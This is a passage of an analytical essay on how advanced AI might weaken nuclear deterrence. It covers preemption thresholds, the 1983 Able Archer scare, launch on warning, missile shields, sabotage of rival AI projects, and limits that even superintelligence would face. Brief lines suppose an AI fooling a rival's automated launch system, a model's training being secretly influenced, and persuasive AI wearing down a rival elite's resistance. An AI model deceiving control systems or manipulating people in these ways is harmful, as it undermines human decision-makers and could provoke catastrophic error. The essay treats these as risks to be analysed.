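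The spiral does appear once the two sides depend on imperfect warning systems. A radar operator can mistake a seagull for a bomber or miss a real bomber, and with the same radar, reducing the risk of one error increases the risk of the other. A government that becomes more afraid of a surprise attack will tell its officers to act on weaker evidence. That raises the chance that it will attack by mistake, which gives its rival a reason to accept weaker evidence too. This cycle can level off or keep escalating, depending on how strongly each side reacts to the other, even if everyone involved is calm and rational.

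A state can therefore benefit from making its rival harder to surprise. Schelling compares the two sides to business partners who don't quite trust each other and keep separate padlocks on the vault. If one partner can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him. By this logic, a country with a large lead in AI and no wish for war should want its rivals to feel sure that their weapons would survive an attack. A secret programme to find those weapons undermines that confidence as soon as the rival suspects it.

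### When striking first looks better than waiting

Suppose a government thinks an attack is coming with probability *q*. Being struck first would cost it *D*. Striking first would cost it *F*, including whatever retaliation it then suffers. (In the attacker's calculation earlier, *D* stood for the damage from retaliation.) Waiting costs *qD* on average, so striking first looks better only when

*q* > *F*/*D*.

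If both sides' weapons would survive an attack, striking first gains almost nothing. With *D* at 100 and *F* at 95, the government would have to be more than 95% sure that an attack was coming for a first strike to make sense, and warnings are rarely that reliable.

A state that expects to lose nearly all its weapons if it is hit first may be more willing to strike early. If striking early would disrupt the rival's attack enough to cut the state's losses from 100 to 40, the threshold for doing so falls to 40%. With the warning software in the earlier example, one alarm raised the estimated chance of an attack to only about 8%, but a second, independent alarm would raise it to 89%, well above that threshold. The two alarms would seldom be independent, since the same exercise or software fault could set off both, but a frightened cabinet might not allow for that.

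Firing weapons that a threatened state would otherwise lose helps it only if doing so reduces the harm it suffers, although people often describe such a state as having to "use them or lose them". A small nuclear power that attacked the United States would almost certainly be destroyed in return. If an American disarming strike could spare most civilians, as Lieber and Press think greater accuracy might allow, *F* could be larger than *D*, and the rule would never favour striking first. An early strike makes sense only if it might stop the attack, for example by destroying the airfields the attacker needs or by frightening the attacker's leaders into calling it off.

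The rule also allows only two choices, attacking and doing nothing. Suppose the vulnerable state puts the chance of attack at 50%. Its expected loss is then 50 if it waits and 40 if it strikes, so the rule favours striking. But the state might be able to send its launchers into the countryside and its submarines to sea, for a loss of 2. If this spoils the attacker's plan and cuts the chance of attack to 10%, the total expected loss is 12. Dispersal is better than striking if it brings the chance of attack below 38%. It might not do so if the rival mistook the dispersal for preparations to attack.

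Waiting also helps because officers can use the time to check a warning. And *q* depends partly on what the threatened state does, so it isn't a fixed number that better intelligence could reveal.

### The war scare of 1983

The most disputed case of a nuclear power fearing a surprise attack dates from November 1983, when relations between Washington and Moscow were very bad. The KGB had by then spent two years running RYaN, its search for signs of an American first strike. RYaN used reports from agents and a computer model that weighed 40,000 military, political and economic factors. The model estimated that Soviet power had fallen to 45% of American power by 1984.

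That month NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which headquarters staff practised moving from conventional to nuclear war. NATO had run similar exercises before, but this one had some new features. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) reports that the wider series of manoeuvres began with 170 flights that carried 19,000 American soldiers to Europe in radio silence. Some aircraft taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads.

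Soviet forces and their allies responded by flying more than 36 intelligence missions and suspending all other flights from 4 to 10 November, probably to keep more aircraft ready for combat. Helicopters moved nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, saw signs of unusual activity but advised against raising the American alert level. He later came to think the danger had been serious, and a complaint he made before retiring led a presidential advisory board to investigate.

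In a secret 1990 report, the board concluded that the United States might have put its relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger". The board called Perroots's decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed". It also faulted American analysts for assuming that Soviet leaders knew, as the Americans did, that the United States would not start a world war.

The historian Simon Miles (2021) thinks this account is badly wrong because it relies on what Americans inferred about Soviet fears. *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* draws on files and interviews from the Soviet side. East German officers knew the exercise's script beforehand and wrote that its nuclear phase did not reflect NATO's real view of the world. Czechoslovak intelligence gave Able Archer little more than a page. General Andrian Danilevich, the Soviet General Staff's chief adviser on nuclear doctrine, remembered great tension but said there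 was never a "war scare". A month before the exercise, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence told East German colleagues that RYaN was still with a research institute and that the central decisions about it had not yet been made.

Much of the alarm in the West came from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who was secretly working for Britain and reported an urgent telegram from Moscow during the exercise. But he later said that Soviet intelligence professionals did not take the warning system seriously. Miles notes in *The War Scare That Wasn't* that several other historians who use Warsaw Pact sources, including Mark Kramer and Vojtech Mastny, also doubt that war was close.

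Miles has the stronger case about the Soviet leadership. Retired generals may play down their old fears, but files written at the time are harder to dismiss. There is also good evidence that some air units went on unusual alert. In *Comments on Memorandum of Lieutenant General Perroots*, the CIA accepted that Soviet air forces in Central Europe had taken up an "abnormally high alert posture". But a 1984 American intelligence estimate argued that a government expecting nuclear war would have alerted far more than a few air units. Some of the evidence is still secret, and the State Department has withdrawn 15 pages on the exercise from its published history, according to the National Security Archive's *The Censored History of Able Archer 83*.

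In both accounts, the Soviet units prepared and waited. The danger would probably have been greatest if NATO had then responded with an alert of its own.

Spying may have helped to keep the peace. A general on the Soviet staff said that the Soviets listened to the hourly test signal on NATO's nuclear release network and believed they would recognise a real order to fire. If AI let the United States close every such leak, a rival would lose this reassurance, even if Washington did not intend to attack.

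### How rare are preemptive wars?

Preemptive wars have been very rare. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter examined 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980 and found only three that began as preemptive attacks: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967. He thinks leaders hold back partly because the side that strikes first takes the blame. Leaders who recognise that fear is driving both sides towards war may also try to reduce tensions.

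Reiter counted wars, so nuclear crises that ended peacefully are not in his figures. Including them would make preemption look even rarer, but there have been few. Even 20 serious crises between nuclear powers without a preemptive strike would show only that the rate was probably below 15%, by the same rule engineers use for missile tests.

A bigger problem with relying on this record is that in most nuclear crises the larger powers have believed that enough weapons would survive on both sides, so striking first offered them little. Israel had more to gain from striking first in 1967. It destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground in a few hours, and might have lost many of its own aircraft if Egypt had attacked first. If AI made nuclear forces easy to find, leaders would face a situation more like the one in 1967, and Reiter's average is weak evidence of how they would behave.

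Still, a mistaken preemptive attack has much worse consequences when nuclear weapons are involved, and governments have tolerated some alarming provocations. Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, counts India's 2025 strikes on Pakistan as an attack on infrastructure related to nuclear weapons, and warns in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that such attacks could prompt nuclear retaliation. India denied hitting a nuclear site. Either way, Pakistan did not use its nuclear weapons.

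A frightened government can't rely on its rival being as restrained as the United States was when it alone had nuclear weapons. *Historical Trends on Preemption* attributes that restraint mainly to a moral aversion to starting wars. Soviet leaders had no way to measure that aversion or to know whether the next president would share it.

### What a frightened state is more likely to do

A government that fears for its weapons can usually protect them without starting a war, but some ways of protecting them are dangerous. James Fearon thinks AI will not make a disarming strike reliable, but he warns in Kreps and colleagues that better targeting or missile defence could lead to "costly or dangerous changes in posture and control mechanisms".

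Launch on warning is attractive to any state with missiles in silos, because it needs no new missiles. The United States has kept this option since 1979. According to *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues, 2023), the missiles have to leave within about 30 minutes of a reliable warning, and the launch itself takes at least five. That leaves at most about 25 minutes to detect the attack, assess it, reach the president and get a decision.

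Russia's published policy allows it to use nuclear weapons once it has reliable information that ballistic missiles are on their way. China, which long planned to absorb an attack before retaliating, is moving towards launch on warning. The Pentagon's December 2025 report on China's military estimated that Beijing had loaded more than 100 missiles into its new silo fields. It also said that Chinese satellites could detect a missile launch within about 90 seconds and alert a command centre two or three minutes later.

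In September 1983, six weeks before Able Archer, the Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged correctly that the report was false. AI might help officers like Petrov compare more sensors in the time available, but Falcone and colleagues worry about its training, because real missile attacks are so rare that engineers have to rely largely on simulated ones. Software that has mostly learned from Russian and Chinese missiles might misread a new North Korean one. Operators may also come to trust the software too much if it correctly reports "no attack" every day for years, since it has never had to recognise a real attack.

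Even a small annual risk adds up. If launch on warning brought a 1% chance of a mistaken launch each year, the chance of at least one over 30 years would be about 26%.

Falcone and colleagues favour an alternative called "decide under attack". After a warning, the president could order a delayed strike that would go ahead even if the president died or lost contact, and could cancel it if the warning proved false. This suits the United States, which has submarines at sea and, according to simulations at MIT, would still have hundreds of missiles in its silos after a Russian attack. It is less useful to a state that expects to have no weapons left to fire after an attack.

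Launch on warning also fails if the attacker can blind the warning system, so a state that fears cyberattacks may prefer to disperse its launchers from their garages, which doesn't commit it to firing them. But weapons on the road are more exposed to accidents and theft, and crews cannot stay out indefinitely. An attacker that is almost ready may also feel it has to strike before the launchers disperse, which brings back Schelling's problem within hours.

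A state that fears losing its leaders in an attack can arrange for others to launch its nuclear weapons. Russia has done this with its Perimeter system, and North Korea with a 2022 law that orders an automatic strike if an attack endangers its command system. The North Korean law also permits nuclear use when a nuclear or non-nuclear attack on the country's leaders or nuclear command appears imminent, so it allows preemption as well as retaliation. North Korea was responding to a specific threat, since South Korea has openly planned to kill the North's leaders if the North attacks with nuclear weapons. The law does not explain who would carry out an "automatic" strike, or how they would distinguish a decapitation strike from a communications failure.

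*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that automated launch decisions might appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground. These states would also find it hardest to protect an automated system from a rival whose better AI might learn to fool it.

Building more weapons is slower but leaves the launch decision with the leader. If failures are independent, the seven-link attack that had a 49% chance of destroying all ten targets would have a 24% chance against 20 and a 6% chance against 40. The Pentagon estimated China's stockpile in the low 600s of warheads in 2024 and expected it to exceed 1,000 by 2030. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. Kimball describes China, Russia and the United States as seeking to expand their deployed forces, and each can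 cite the others as the reason.

Finally, a state can attack the satellites that its rival would use to find its launchers. In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its own old satellites with a missile, leaving more than 1,500 pieces of debris large enough to track. In 2024 American officials said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon for use against satellites, which Vladimir Putin denied. Some military satellites also warn of missile attacks. If their owner suddenly lost them, it might conclude that the other side had begun a first strike. Even jamming a warning satellite for an hour, though less dangerous than blowing it up, might cause as much alarm.

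Russian leaders have also spoken about striking first. In December 2022 Putin said that Russia might consider adopting the disarming strike, which he described as an American idea. Russia's actions since then fit better with protecting its ability to retaliate, but a planner in Washington could not ignore the remark.

### Reactions to a missile shield that does not exist yet

Golden Dome is an American plan to defend the whole country against missiles, partly with interceptors in orbit. President Trump said in May 2025 that it would cost $175 billion and be working within about three years. Even an imperfect defense might stop the few missiles a rival had left after a disarming strike.

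Earlier that month, Russia and China had called the plan "deeply destabilizing" in a joint statement. North Korea's foreign ministry described it as a scenario for nuclear war in outer space. The Kremlin's spokesman was milder after Trump's announcement, saying that a missile shield was a sovereign matter for the United States. In October 2025 Putin announced a long test flight of Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile meant to get around American defences. Golden Dome did not prompt all this activity, since Putin had unveiled Burevestnik in 2018 and China's silo fields are also older than the plan. But the reactions so far resemble those to earlier missile defences, when rivals protested and developed new weapons but did not attack.

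Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, argues in his chapter in Kreps and colleagues that leaders' beliefs and expectations about advanced AI affect the risk of war more than its actual rate of progress, which is why an unfinished capability can matter so much. In the rule above, *q* and *D* are the frightened leader's own estimates, so a leader who wrongly thinks a rival can disarm his country will use the same numbers as one who is right. The mistake may even be harder to correct, because a rival that knows it has no such capability may not realise that anyone is afraid of it.

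Mueller's example of strategic desperation is Japan in 1941, which attacked a much stronger country because its leaders could not accept the alternative. He can imagine Chinese leaders feeling the same way if they were about to lose the AI race decisively, but he thinks this is unlikely because leaders dislike knowingly taking large risks and deterrence usually works. Rendall and colleagues think unjustified fears of a first strike might make states "quick on the trigger in a crisis", but they also expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make a preventive war less likely.

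Mueller advises the country that leads in AI to avoid overselling what the technology can do in war. He admits that the American government has limited influence over such claims, since AI companies have strong reasons to impress investors. Predictions of a "strategic monopoly" may be meant as warnings, but an anxious reader in Beijing could take them as a statement of American aims.

Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the same volume, thinks the most dangerous time is a long period in which nobody knows what anyone else's AI can do, so she argues that faster and more open progress might be safer. Openness would help if the truth was reassuring. But if one country really was close to being able to disarm another, the threatened country would learn that its fears were justified and roughly how long it had left to act.

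### Attacking the AI instead of the missiles

A state that fears what its rival's AI might do could try to stop the AI project long before anyone uses it to plan a strike. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose a system of deterrence based on this threat, which they call "mutual assured AI malfunction". Under this system, no state would bid for AI dominance, because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project by interfering with model training or, if that failed, by physically attacking its data centres.

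Michael Mazarr of RAND finds the threat hard to believe. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he points out that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Neither would know when to attack, because no obvious threshold separates a worrying AI project from an intolerable one. In an earlier essay, he and two colleagues warned that each side would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia". A policy meant to prevent a hair-trigger nuclear standoff could therefore create a similar standoff over data centres.

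Mazarr would prefer the two countries to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other's progress closely, and make their own systems harder to destroy. He accepts that promises alone would not be enough. He also assumes that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps, unevenly across fields, so that no single moment gives one side control over the other. That assumption now looks less safe. Kimball notes that leading technologists warned in July 2026 that they might be close to automating AI research, which could make progress much faster.

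Quiet sabotage may be more likely than bombing. Mueller notes that threats of retaliation do little to deter an attacker who expects not to be identified, although attacks small enough to conceal may also achieve less. A hacker who ruined one training run might delay a project by weeks. Stopping a large national programme would probably require open attacks on the territory of a nuclear power, which would carry much the same risk of war as a strike on its missiles.

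## Could much more capable AI remove these limits?

States can't be sure that no AI will ever disarm them, and this gives them much more reason to sabotage a rival's data centres. The evidence that militaries adopt AI slowly, and that nobody can rehearse a disarming strike, comes from a time when people still did most of the work. A few writers have considered what happens when AI does it instead, and they disagree about how much protection nuclear states would keep.

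### What if military hardware cost a tenth as much?

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), by Govind Pimpale of the Foundation for American Innovation, makes the most detailed case that AI could make a first strike practical. Pimpale argues that finding submarines, tracking mobile launchers and stopping missiles are all physically possible but have been too expensive on the scale required. He expects AI-assisted research to cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. A state with a large lead in AI, he argues, could then afford to do all three at once.

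He relies on the cost-exchange ratio, which compares what one side spends to add a weapon with what the other must spend to neutralise it. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, which puts the defender at a disadvantage. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 and missiles still cost $1 million, the defender would have the advantage. But that would require a hundredfold cut, and the tenfold cut he predicts would only make the two prices equal.

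Pimpale's evidence comes from the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development makes up 28% to 48% of their spending and administration another 21% to 22%, and both are mostly desk work. Parts are also expensive largely because of desk work. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 although its components may cost only a few thousand. He expects even larger savings in defence, where contractors pay extra for paperwork and for staff with security clearances. An AI needs clearance only once, however many copies its owner runs.

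Pimpale's longer version, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, is set between 2032 and 2038, when AI systems do most programming and routine office work. He assumes neither superintelligence nor progress in robotics. He expected AI systems to handle software tasks lasting several days by the early 2030s. Models were often finishing tasks of a day or more by late 2026, so his dates may be too late.

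His other assumptions favour the attacker more. He assumes that either the United States or China is well ahead of the other, and that both have already built AI into their militaries and defence industries as far as possible. He sets aside whether a leader would order the strike. Under these assumptions, he estimates that a state with a large enough lead could gain the ability to disarm its rival in two to five years.

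Pimpale thinks missile defence makes the scheme viable because an attacker that can shoot down a few surviving missiles doesn't need every link of every kill chain to work. This is a good answer to the problem of small errors adding up, but the defence would have to be enormous. He counts only 44 American interceptors against long-range missiles, each with a 55% chance of a hit, and imagines thousands more on the ground and about 100,000 in orbit.

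The companies' accounts don't quite support a tenfold saving. If AI made all their research and administration free, building and launching the rockets would still cost 31% to 51% of what they spend now, so total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold saving, those remaining costs would also have to fall by between two-thirds and four-fifths. Pimpale could reply that every supplier would make the same savings, which is probably true, but parts such as star trackers are expensive partly because companies sell so few of them. An order for 100,000 interceptors would spread the research cost over many more parts, so AI would save less on each one.

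### A more powerful AI, and a more doubtful verdict

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay posted on an online forum, assumes far more capable AI than Pimpale does. In its scenario, the AI improves itself, the American government uses it to automate military research, and the United States jumps years, decades or even centuries ahead of its rivals. Even so, the essay considers a first strike alone unlikely to destroy a rival's weapons. It expects an attack on the command system to buy minutes or hours at most, and a missile shield to take years to build. It considers a partial strike combined with a partial shield more plausible.

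According to the essay, the United States would need more than 1,600 interceptors in orbit to reliably destroy one North Korean missile, because it can't know where the launch will come from and has to cover the whole planet. At $100,000 each, those would cost $160 million, and Pimpale's shield of 100,000 would cost $10 billion. At 1,600 interceptors per missile, the shield could stop about 60 such missiles launched together from one area, and fewer if they climbed faster.

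That might be enough to deal with the survivors of a first strike, but the rival can add missiles. Suppose each missile costs $50 million rather than the illustrative $1 million. For every extra missile that reached the shield, the attacker would spend more than three times what the missile cost the rival. If the first strike destroyed nine of every ten extra missiles, though, the rival would have to spend $500 million to get one as far as the shield, and the attacker would spend less than the rival. These figures leave out the cost of the extra warheads. The shield could therefore give the attacker a cost advantage only if the first strike already worked well, and the attacker still couldn't rehearse that strike.

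According to the essay, whether the United States could disarm a nuclear rival depends on the rival. It would probably fail against China, because China has its own AI industry and could keep improving its forces. Russia has many warheads but almost no ability to compete in AI, so its position would weaken over time. Small nuclear powers would be the easiest to overcome.

The rival's own AI makes a large difference. Suppose that automated factories double a country's output every year. A rival that is two years behind but growing just as fast will always have a quarter of the leader's output, which is probably enough for decoys and spare launchers. A rival that doesn't grow will have about a thousandth of the leader's output after ten years. Even that advantage might not be enough to disarm the rival. The United States already has an advantage of about that size over North Korea and has not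 disarmed it, though it has never spent more than a small fraction of its economy on trying.

The main danger to a state left far behind may be gradual coercion rather than disarmament by force. The essay describes how a leading state could demand one concession at a time, each too small to justify a nuclear war, while its economy and conventional forces pulled further ahead. Persuasive AI might help convince the rival's elite that resistance was pointless. But nobody can predict which concession a leader will refuse, and a rival with trustworthy AI advisers would be harder to manipulate.

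A reader of the essay suggested that a government whose economy ran mainly on AI might fear retaliation less, because it could keep backups and rebuild after a war. In the break-even formula, that would reduce *D*, the damage from a failed attack. If *D* fell from 99 times the value of victory to nine times, the leader would need a 90% chance of success instead of 99%. The person who replied under the essay accepted that governments might care less about their citizens once they no longer needed their labour, but expected this to lead to reckless bargaining more often than to a deliberate nuclear war.

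### A century of undersea research in ten years

Pruet and colleagues imagine AI bringing a century of progress in undersea sensing between 2030 and 2040, as an illustration rather than a prediction of dates. In their example, scientists in 2040 would have knowledge that planners had not expected until 50 years after the last Columbia-class submarine retired, and that submarine would not yet have gone on its first deployment.

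The example assumes faster research on finding submarines but leaves out research on hiding them. If both go ten times faster, the hider may keep up. The hunter could still gain an advantage, because a navy can update its sensor software overnight but has to keep a submarine's hull for decades.

It also assumes that research can go ten times faster overall. Pimpale admits that even an infinitely capable AI would eventually have to wait for people to run experiments. Under Amdahl's law, speeding up one part of a job helps less and less as the other parts come to take up most of the time. Suppose a ten-year sensor programme consists of eight years of analysis and design and two years of trials at sea. If AI reduced the eight years to nothing, the trials would still take two years, so the programme would be only five times faster.

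AI might also reduce the number of experiments by choosing them better. If it halved the sea trials, the programme would take one year, making it ten times faster. But a navy testing a sensor in winter storms has to wait for winter, and may need several winters.

Someone then has to build the sensors. The AI industry has the best AI and plenty of money, yet it cannot finish its own data centres as fast as it would like. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) lists delays in connecting data centres to the grid, along with shortages of memory, chip packaging and power equipment. Robots that built power stations and ships would remove some of these delays, but Pimpale leaves them out of his forecast. With today's factories, it could be years before much of a century's worth of new science was in use at sea.

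### What AI has sped up so far

AI has mainly sped up work that is almost entirely thinking. Programmers already use it widely, and Pimpale notes that OpenAI has made discoveries in mathematics and physics. In his longer version, he says the AI models of 2026 are poor at physical reasoning, which they would need to design hardware. He blames their training data, because people rarely write down how everyday objects behave, and expects rapid improvement once AI companies pay for better data.

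AI can also search software for weaknesses, as Anthropic's Mythos model has shown. Pimpale thinks an attacker probably couldn't hack a rival's early-warning system outright, but such weaknesses might let the attacker delay the system or make officers less confident in its reports.

These successes fit a lesson that Pruet and colleagues draw from the history of the field. They write that, with enough computing power and data, deep learning will solve any problem for which people can measure success. They add that progress so far has favoured problems with clear right and wrong answers. In mathematics a program can check a proof, and in computer security a researcher can test an attack on a copy of the software. An attacker can also measure success on some military tasks, such as finding its own truck under a net or hitting its own test missile, and AI will probably get very good at those.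 But nobody can measure the success of a disarming strike until it is over, even with a better simulation.

A leader therefore has less reason to trust AI's plan for a strike than its proof of a theorem. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise whose participants wanted the American government to be able to tell quickly whether a breakthrough in artificial general intelligence gave its owner a lasting advantage. If experienced officials would struggle with that question, a president would struggle even more to judge a claim that every Chinese warhead was now vulnerable. Winter-Levy adds that leaders know what nuclear war looks like but can only guess how bad losing an AI race would be. That should make them wary of risking a nuclear war to avoid losing one.

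AI may also find weaknesses faster than a defender can repair them. A nuclear command network has old equipment and remote posts, so replacing a faulty part everywhere could take months. The defender could remain exposed during that time even if it knew exactly what was wrong.

### AI staff in place of slow organisations

An attacker might not need to reform its bureaucracy if AI could do the bureaucracy's work. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre, a director at RAND, asks what the American government would do if a company announced a model equal to a million of the best programmers. Mitre worries that such a model might suddenly produce a "wonder weapon", perhaps a cyberattack that overwhelmed a rival's defences all at once.

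AI staff could remove some of the delays that have slowed the Pentagon. They could convert incompatible data formats in an afternoon, write the documents that security officials require, and run many of the tests. Pimpale expects them to be good at coordination as well, since one AI agent can pass all its information to another, while human teams often don't know what other teams are doing. A president in a hurry might bypass the existing agencies and give the whole job to a few hundred trusted people and a vast AI workforce.

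AI might even work around intelligence agencies' reluctance to share secrets. A model with access to all their intelligence could analyze one agency's intercepts and another's reports from spies, then give planners only the launchers' locations, without revealing either agency's sources to the other.

But this would put the country's most valuable secrets in one place. A rival that broke into the model, or secretly influenced its training, could learn the whole plan or ruin it. Agencies keep their secrets apart largely to prevent this, so they would have good reason to refuse. The arrangement would also create a new risk of common-cause failure, since one blind spot in the model would affect the intelligence, the targeting and the assessment of whether the plan would work.

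Many organisational delays come from conflicting priorities rather than a shortage of staff. If the navy wants its submarines to protect convoys and the planners want them to follow Chinese missile submarines, more analysis can clarify the choice, but one side still has to give way. A president can settle such disputes by order, and AI might help him see when an agency is stalling, but he would then be overruling or bypassing officers who know the equipment. MacKenzie found that the people closest to guidance systems were the ones who knew their weaknesses, so a plan made without such people might look better than it was.

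Pruet and colleagues suggest that today's organisations may be using AI the way early factory owners used electricity. Those owners replaced a central steam engine with a central electric motor and changed nothing else. Much of the gain came later, after they rebuilt their factories around many small motors. A military designed around AI from the beginning might likewise work much faster than one that adds AI to its existing offices. But it would have no experience of war, and its leaders would have to trust it with an operation that allowed no second attempt.

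### Windows of vulnerability

Whether faster AI progress makes a nuclear power vulnerable also depends on how quickly that power adapts. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy compared how fast AI progress turns into a military advantage with how fast threatened states adapt. If the advantage arrives faster than a state can adapt, the state is vulnerable until it catches up. This can happen because AI leaps ahead or because a government reacts slowly to ordinary progress.

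Suppose the leading state makes a breakthrough on 1 January 2033. It might be a way to build much cheaper sensors, or software that finds launchers in data the state already collects. The delays in this table are invented, except for the three years to build the hardware, which falls within Pimpale's estimate.

| Breakthrough | Attacker ready | Rival notices | Rival has adapted | Window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
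| Hardware, three years to build | January 2036 | January 2034 | July 2036 | Six months |
| The same, but the rival adapts a year faster | January 2036 | January 2034 | July 2035 | None |
| Software, one year to put into use | January 2034 | January 2035 | July 2035 | 18 months |
| Software, four years to put into use | January 2037 | January 2035 | July 2035 | None |

The software breakthrough opens the longest window because the rival takes two years to discover that it has a problem, even though it then needs only six months to respond with nets and decoys. Slow adoption by the attacker's military protects the rival. If the military takes four years to adopt the software, the rival will have finished adapting before the attacker is ready.

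An attacker that is "ready" in this table would also be less prepared than its leader would want. If the attacker with the quick software spent another year testing the plan and persuading its president, only six months of the window would remain. The attacker wouldn't know this, because it couldn't see when the rival would finish its decoys. If it waited for more evidence, it might strike after the window had closed without realizing it.

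The attacker can try to reopen a window by finding a way to defeat the decoys. Pimpale expects the state with better AI to win this contest because it can improve its designs faster. That depends heavily on the size of its lead, and he puts the current American lead over China at about seven months. If the lead stayed that size, China would have equally good AI seven months after the United States reached the level he describes, with most of his two- to five-year building programme still to go. Pimpale says the American lead could easily reverse, and he is very uncertain which country will end up ahead. But he thinks it fairly likely that one of them will pull away, because governments may stop researchers from carrying secrets between laboratories and because better AI will help to build its own successor. That is possible, but his argument about costs works only if one country does pull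 away.

His plan also has a timing problem. He considers a surprise attack most feasible in peacetime, when most of a rival's weapons are in known places. But putting 100,000 interceptors in orbit would be among the most conspicuous military projects ever. A rival that watched them go up would have years to move its launchers and submarines out of their usual bases, and good reason to keep them away.

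### What even a superintelligence could not do

Some limits would apply however capable the AI became. Geist and Moon's *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do* (2025), a RAND paper, proposes a preliminary framework for identifying them. Vermeer and Heitzenrater's *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable* draws on earlier RAND work to trace such limits to computational complexity, information theory and the difficulty of manipulating the physical world. It covers protecting people from a hostile AI, but a state can use some of the same defences to protect its nuclear forces from a rival's AI.

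Even a much more capable AI could not break a one-time pad, a code that combines a message with a random key of the same length. Without the key, the coded text fits every possible message of that length equally well, so no amount of intelligence can work out which one the sender meant. A defending state could use such pads for orders to its submarines and, if it also used secret keys to authenticate the orders, know that no future computer would read or convincingly forge them.

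*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) explains that a very intelligent AI would be unlikely to break such a limit, but might get around it by making its assumptions false. American codebreakers exploited a false assumption in the 1940s. They couldn't defeat a properly used one-time pad, but a Soviet supplier had printed some of the keys twice, so they could read part of the Soviet traffic. An AI might look for a similar printing mistake, steal the keys or persuade a clerk to copy them.

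In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow until they change the outcome, and AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* argues that some are too small for any intelligence to measure. This rules out perfect long-range forecasts, but it does less to protect a missile crew in the next half-hour, because the weather and the roads won't change much in that time. The crew's decisions would be harder for an attacker to predict, and the crew can deliberately randomize its movements.

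Geist's claim about the complexity of sensor fusion would be the most important limit of all if it held, because no computer could then produce a complete map of the rival's forces. Lin objected that AI can often find a good approximate answer to a problem it can't solve exactly. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) accepts that much of AI works this way, but adds that for some classes of problems even approximate answers are out of reach. Nobody has shown that finding real launchers belongs to one of those classes. Winter-Levy, who is sceptical of a disarming strike, told 80,000 Hours he wasn't sure he would go as far as Geist.

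These limits help a state most when it has deliberately built its defences on them. A code that no computer can break protects only the messages sent in it. A commander's random choice of road protects nothing if all the roads lead past the same camera. The attacker would look for weaker parts of the defence, and better AI would help find them.

### Preparing for a sudden advance

States can shorten or prevent a window of vulnerability by preparing before they know what the breakthrough will be. In the example, a rival that had put up its nets and bought its decoys before 2033 would have been safe from the new software even without knowing about it.

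In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend this kind of preparation to the United States. Their strategy is inspired by the changes that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry, when neither superpower could expect to gain by striking first. They want the country to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop ways of countering new AI-enabled weapons quickly. The strategy does not depend on winning the race to artificial general intelligence or on slowing it down, which is an advantage when nobody knows how fast the technology will advance. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) also wants resilience and risk management at the centre of national AI strategy.

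Winter-Levy and Lalwani suggest that governments search their nuclear systems, especially their networks, for weaknesses that advanced AI could exploit, and bring AI specialists into nuclear planning. These precautions would be worth taking however fast AI progresses. Lalwani thinks governments should take a very fast takeoff seriously even if they consider it unlikely. People who know how quickly AI is improving seldom talk to those who know how nuclear forces operate, such as how a submarine receives its orders. As a result, a government might learn of a dangerous AI breakthrough and still take months to work out which of its weapons it affected.

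Some preparations would alarm a rival. A large missile shield might help a country survive a surprise attack, but it would also help that country intercept a rival's surviving missiles after striking first. Spare command posts, protected data centres and better-guarded codes are less threatening because they don't help to find or destroy another country's weapons.
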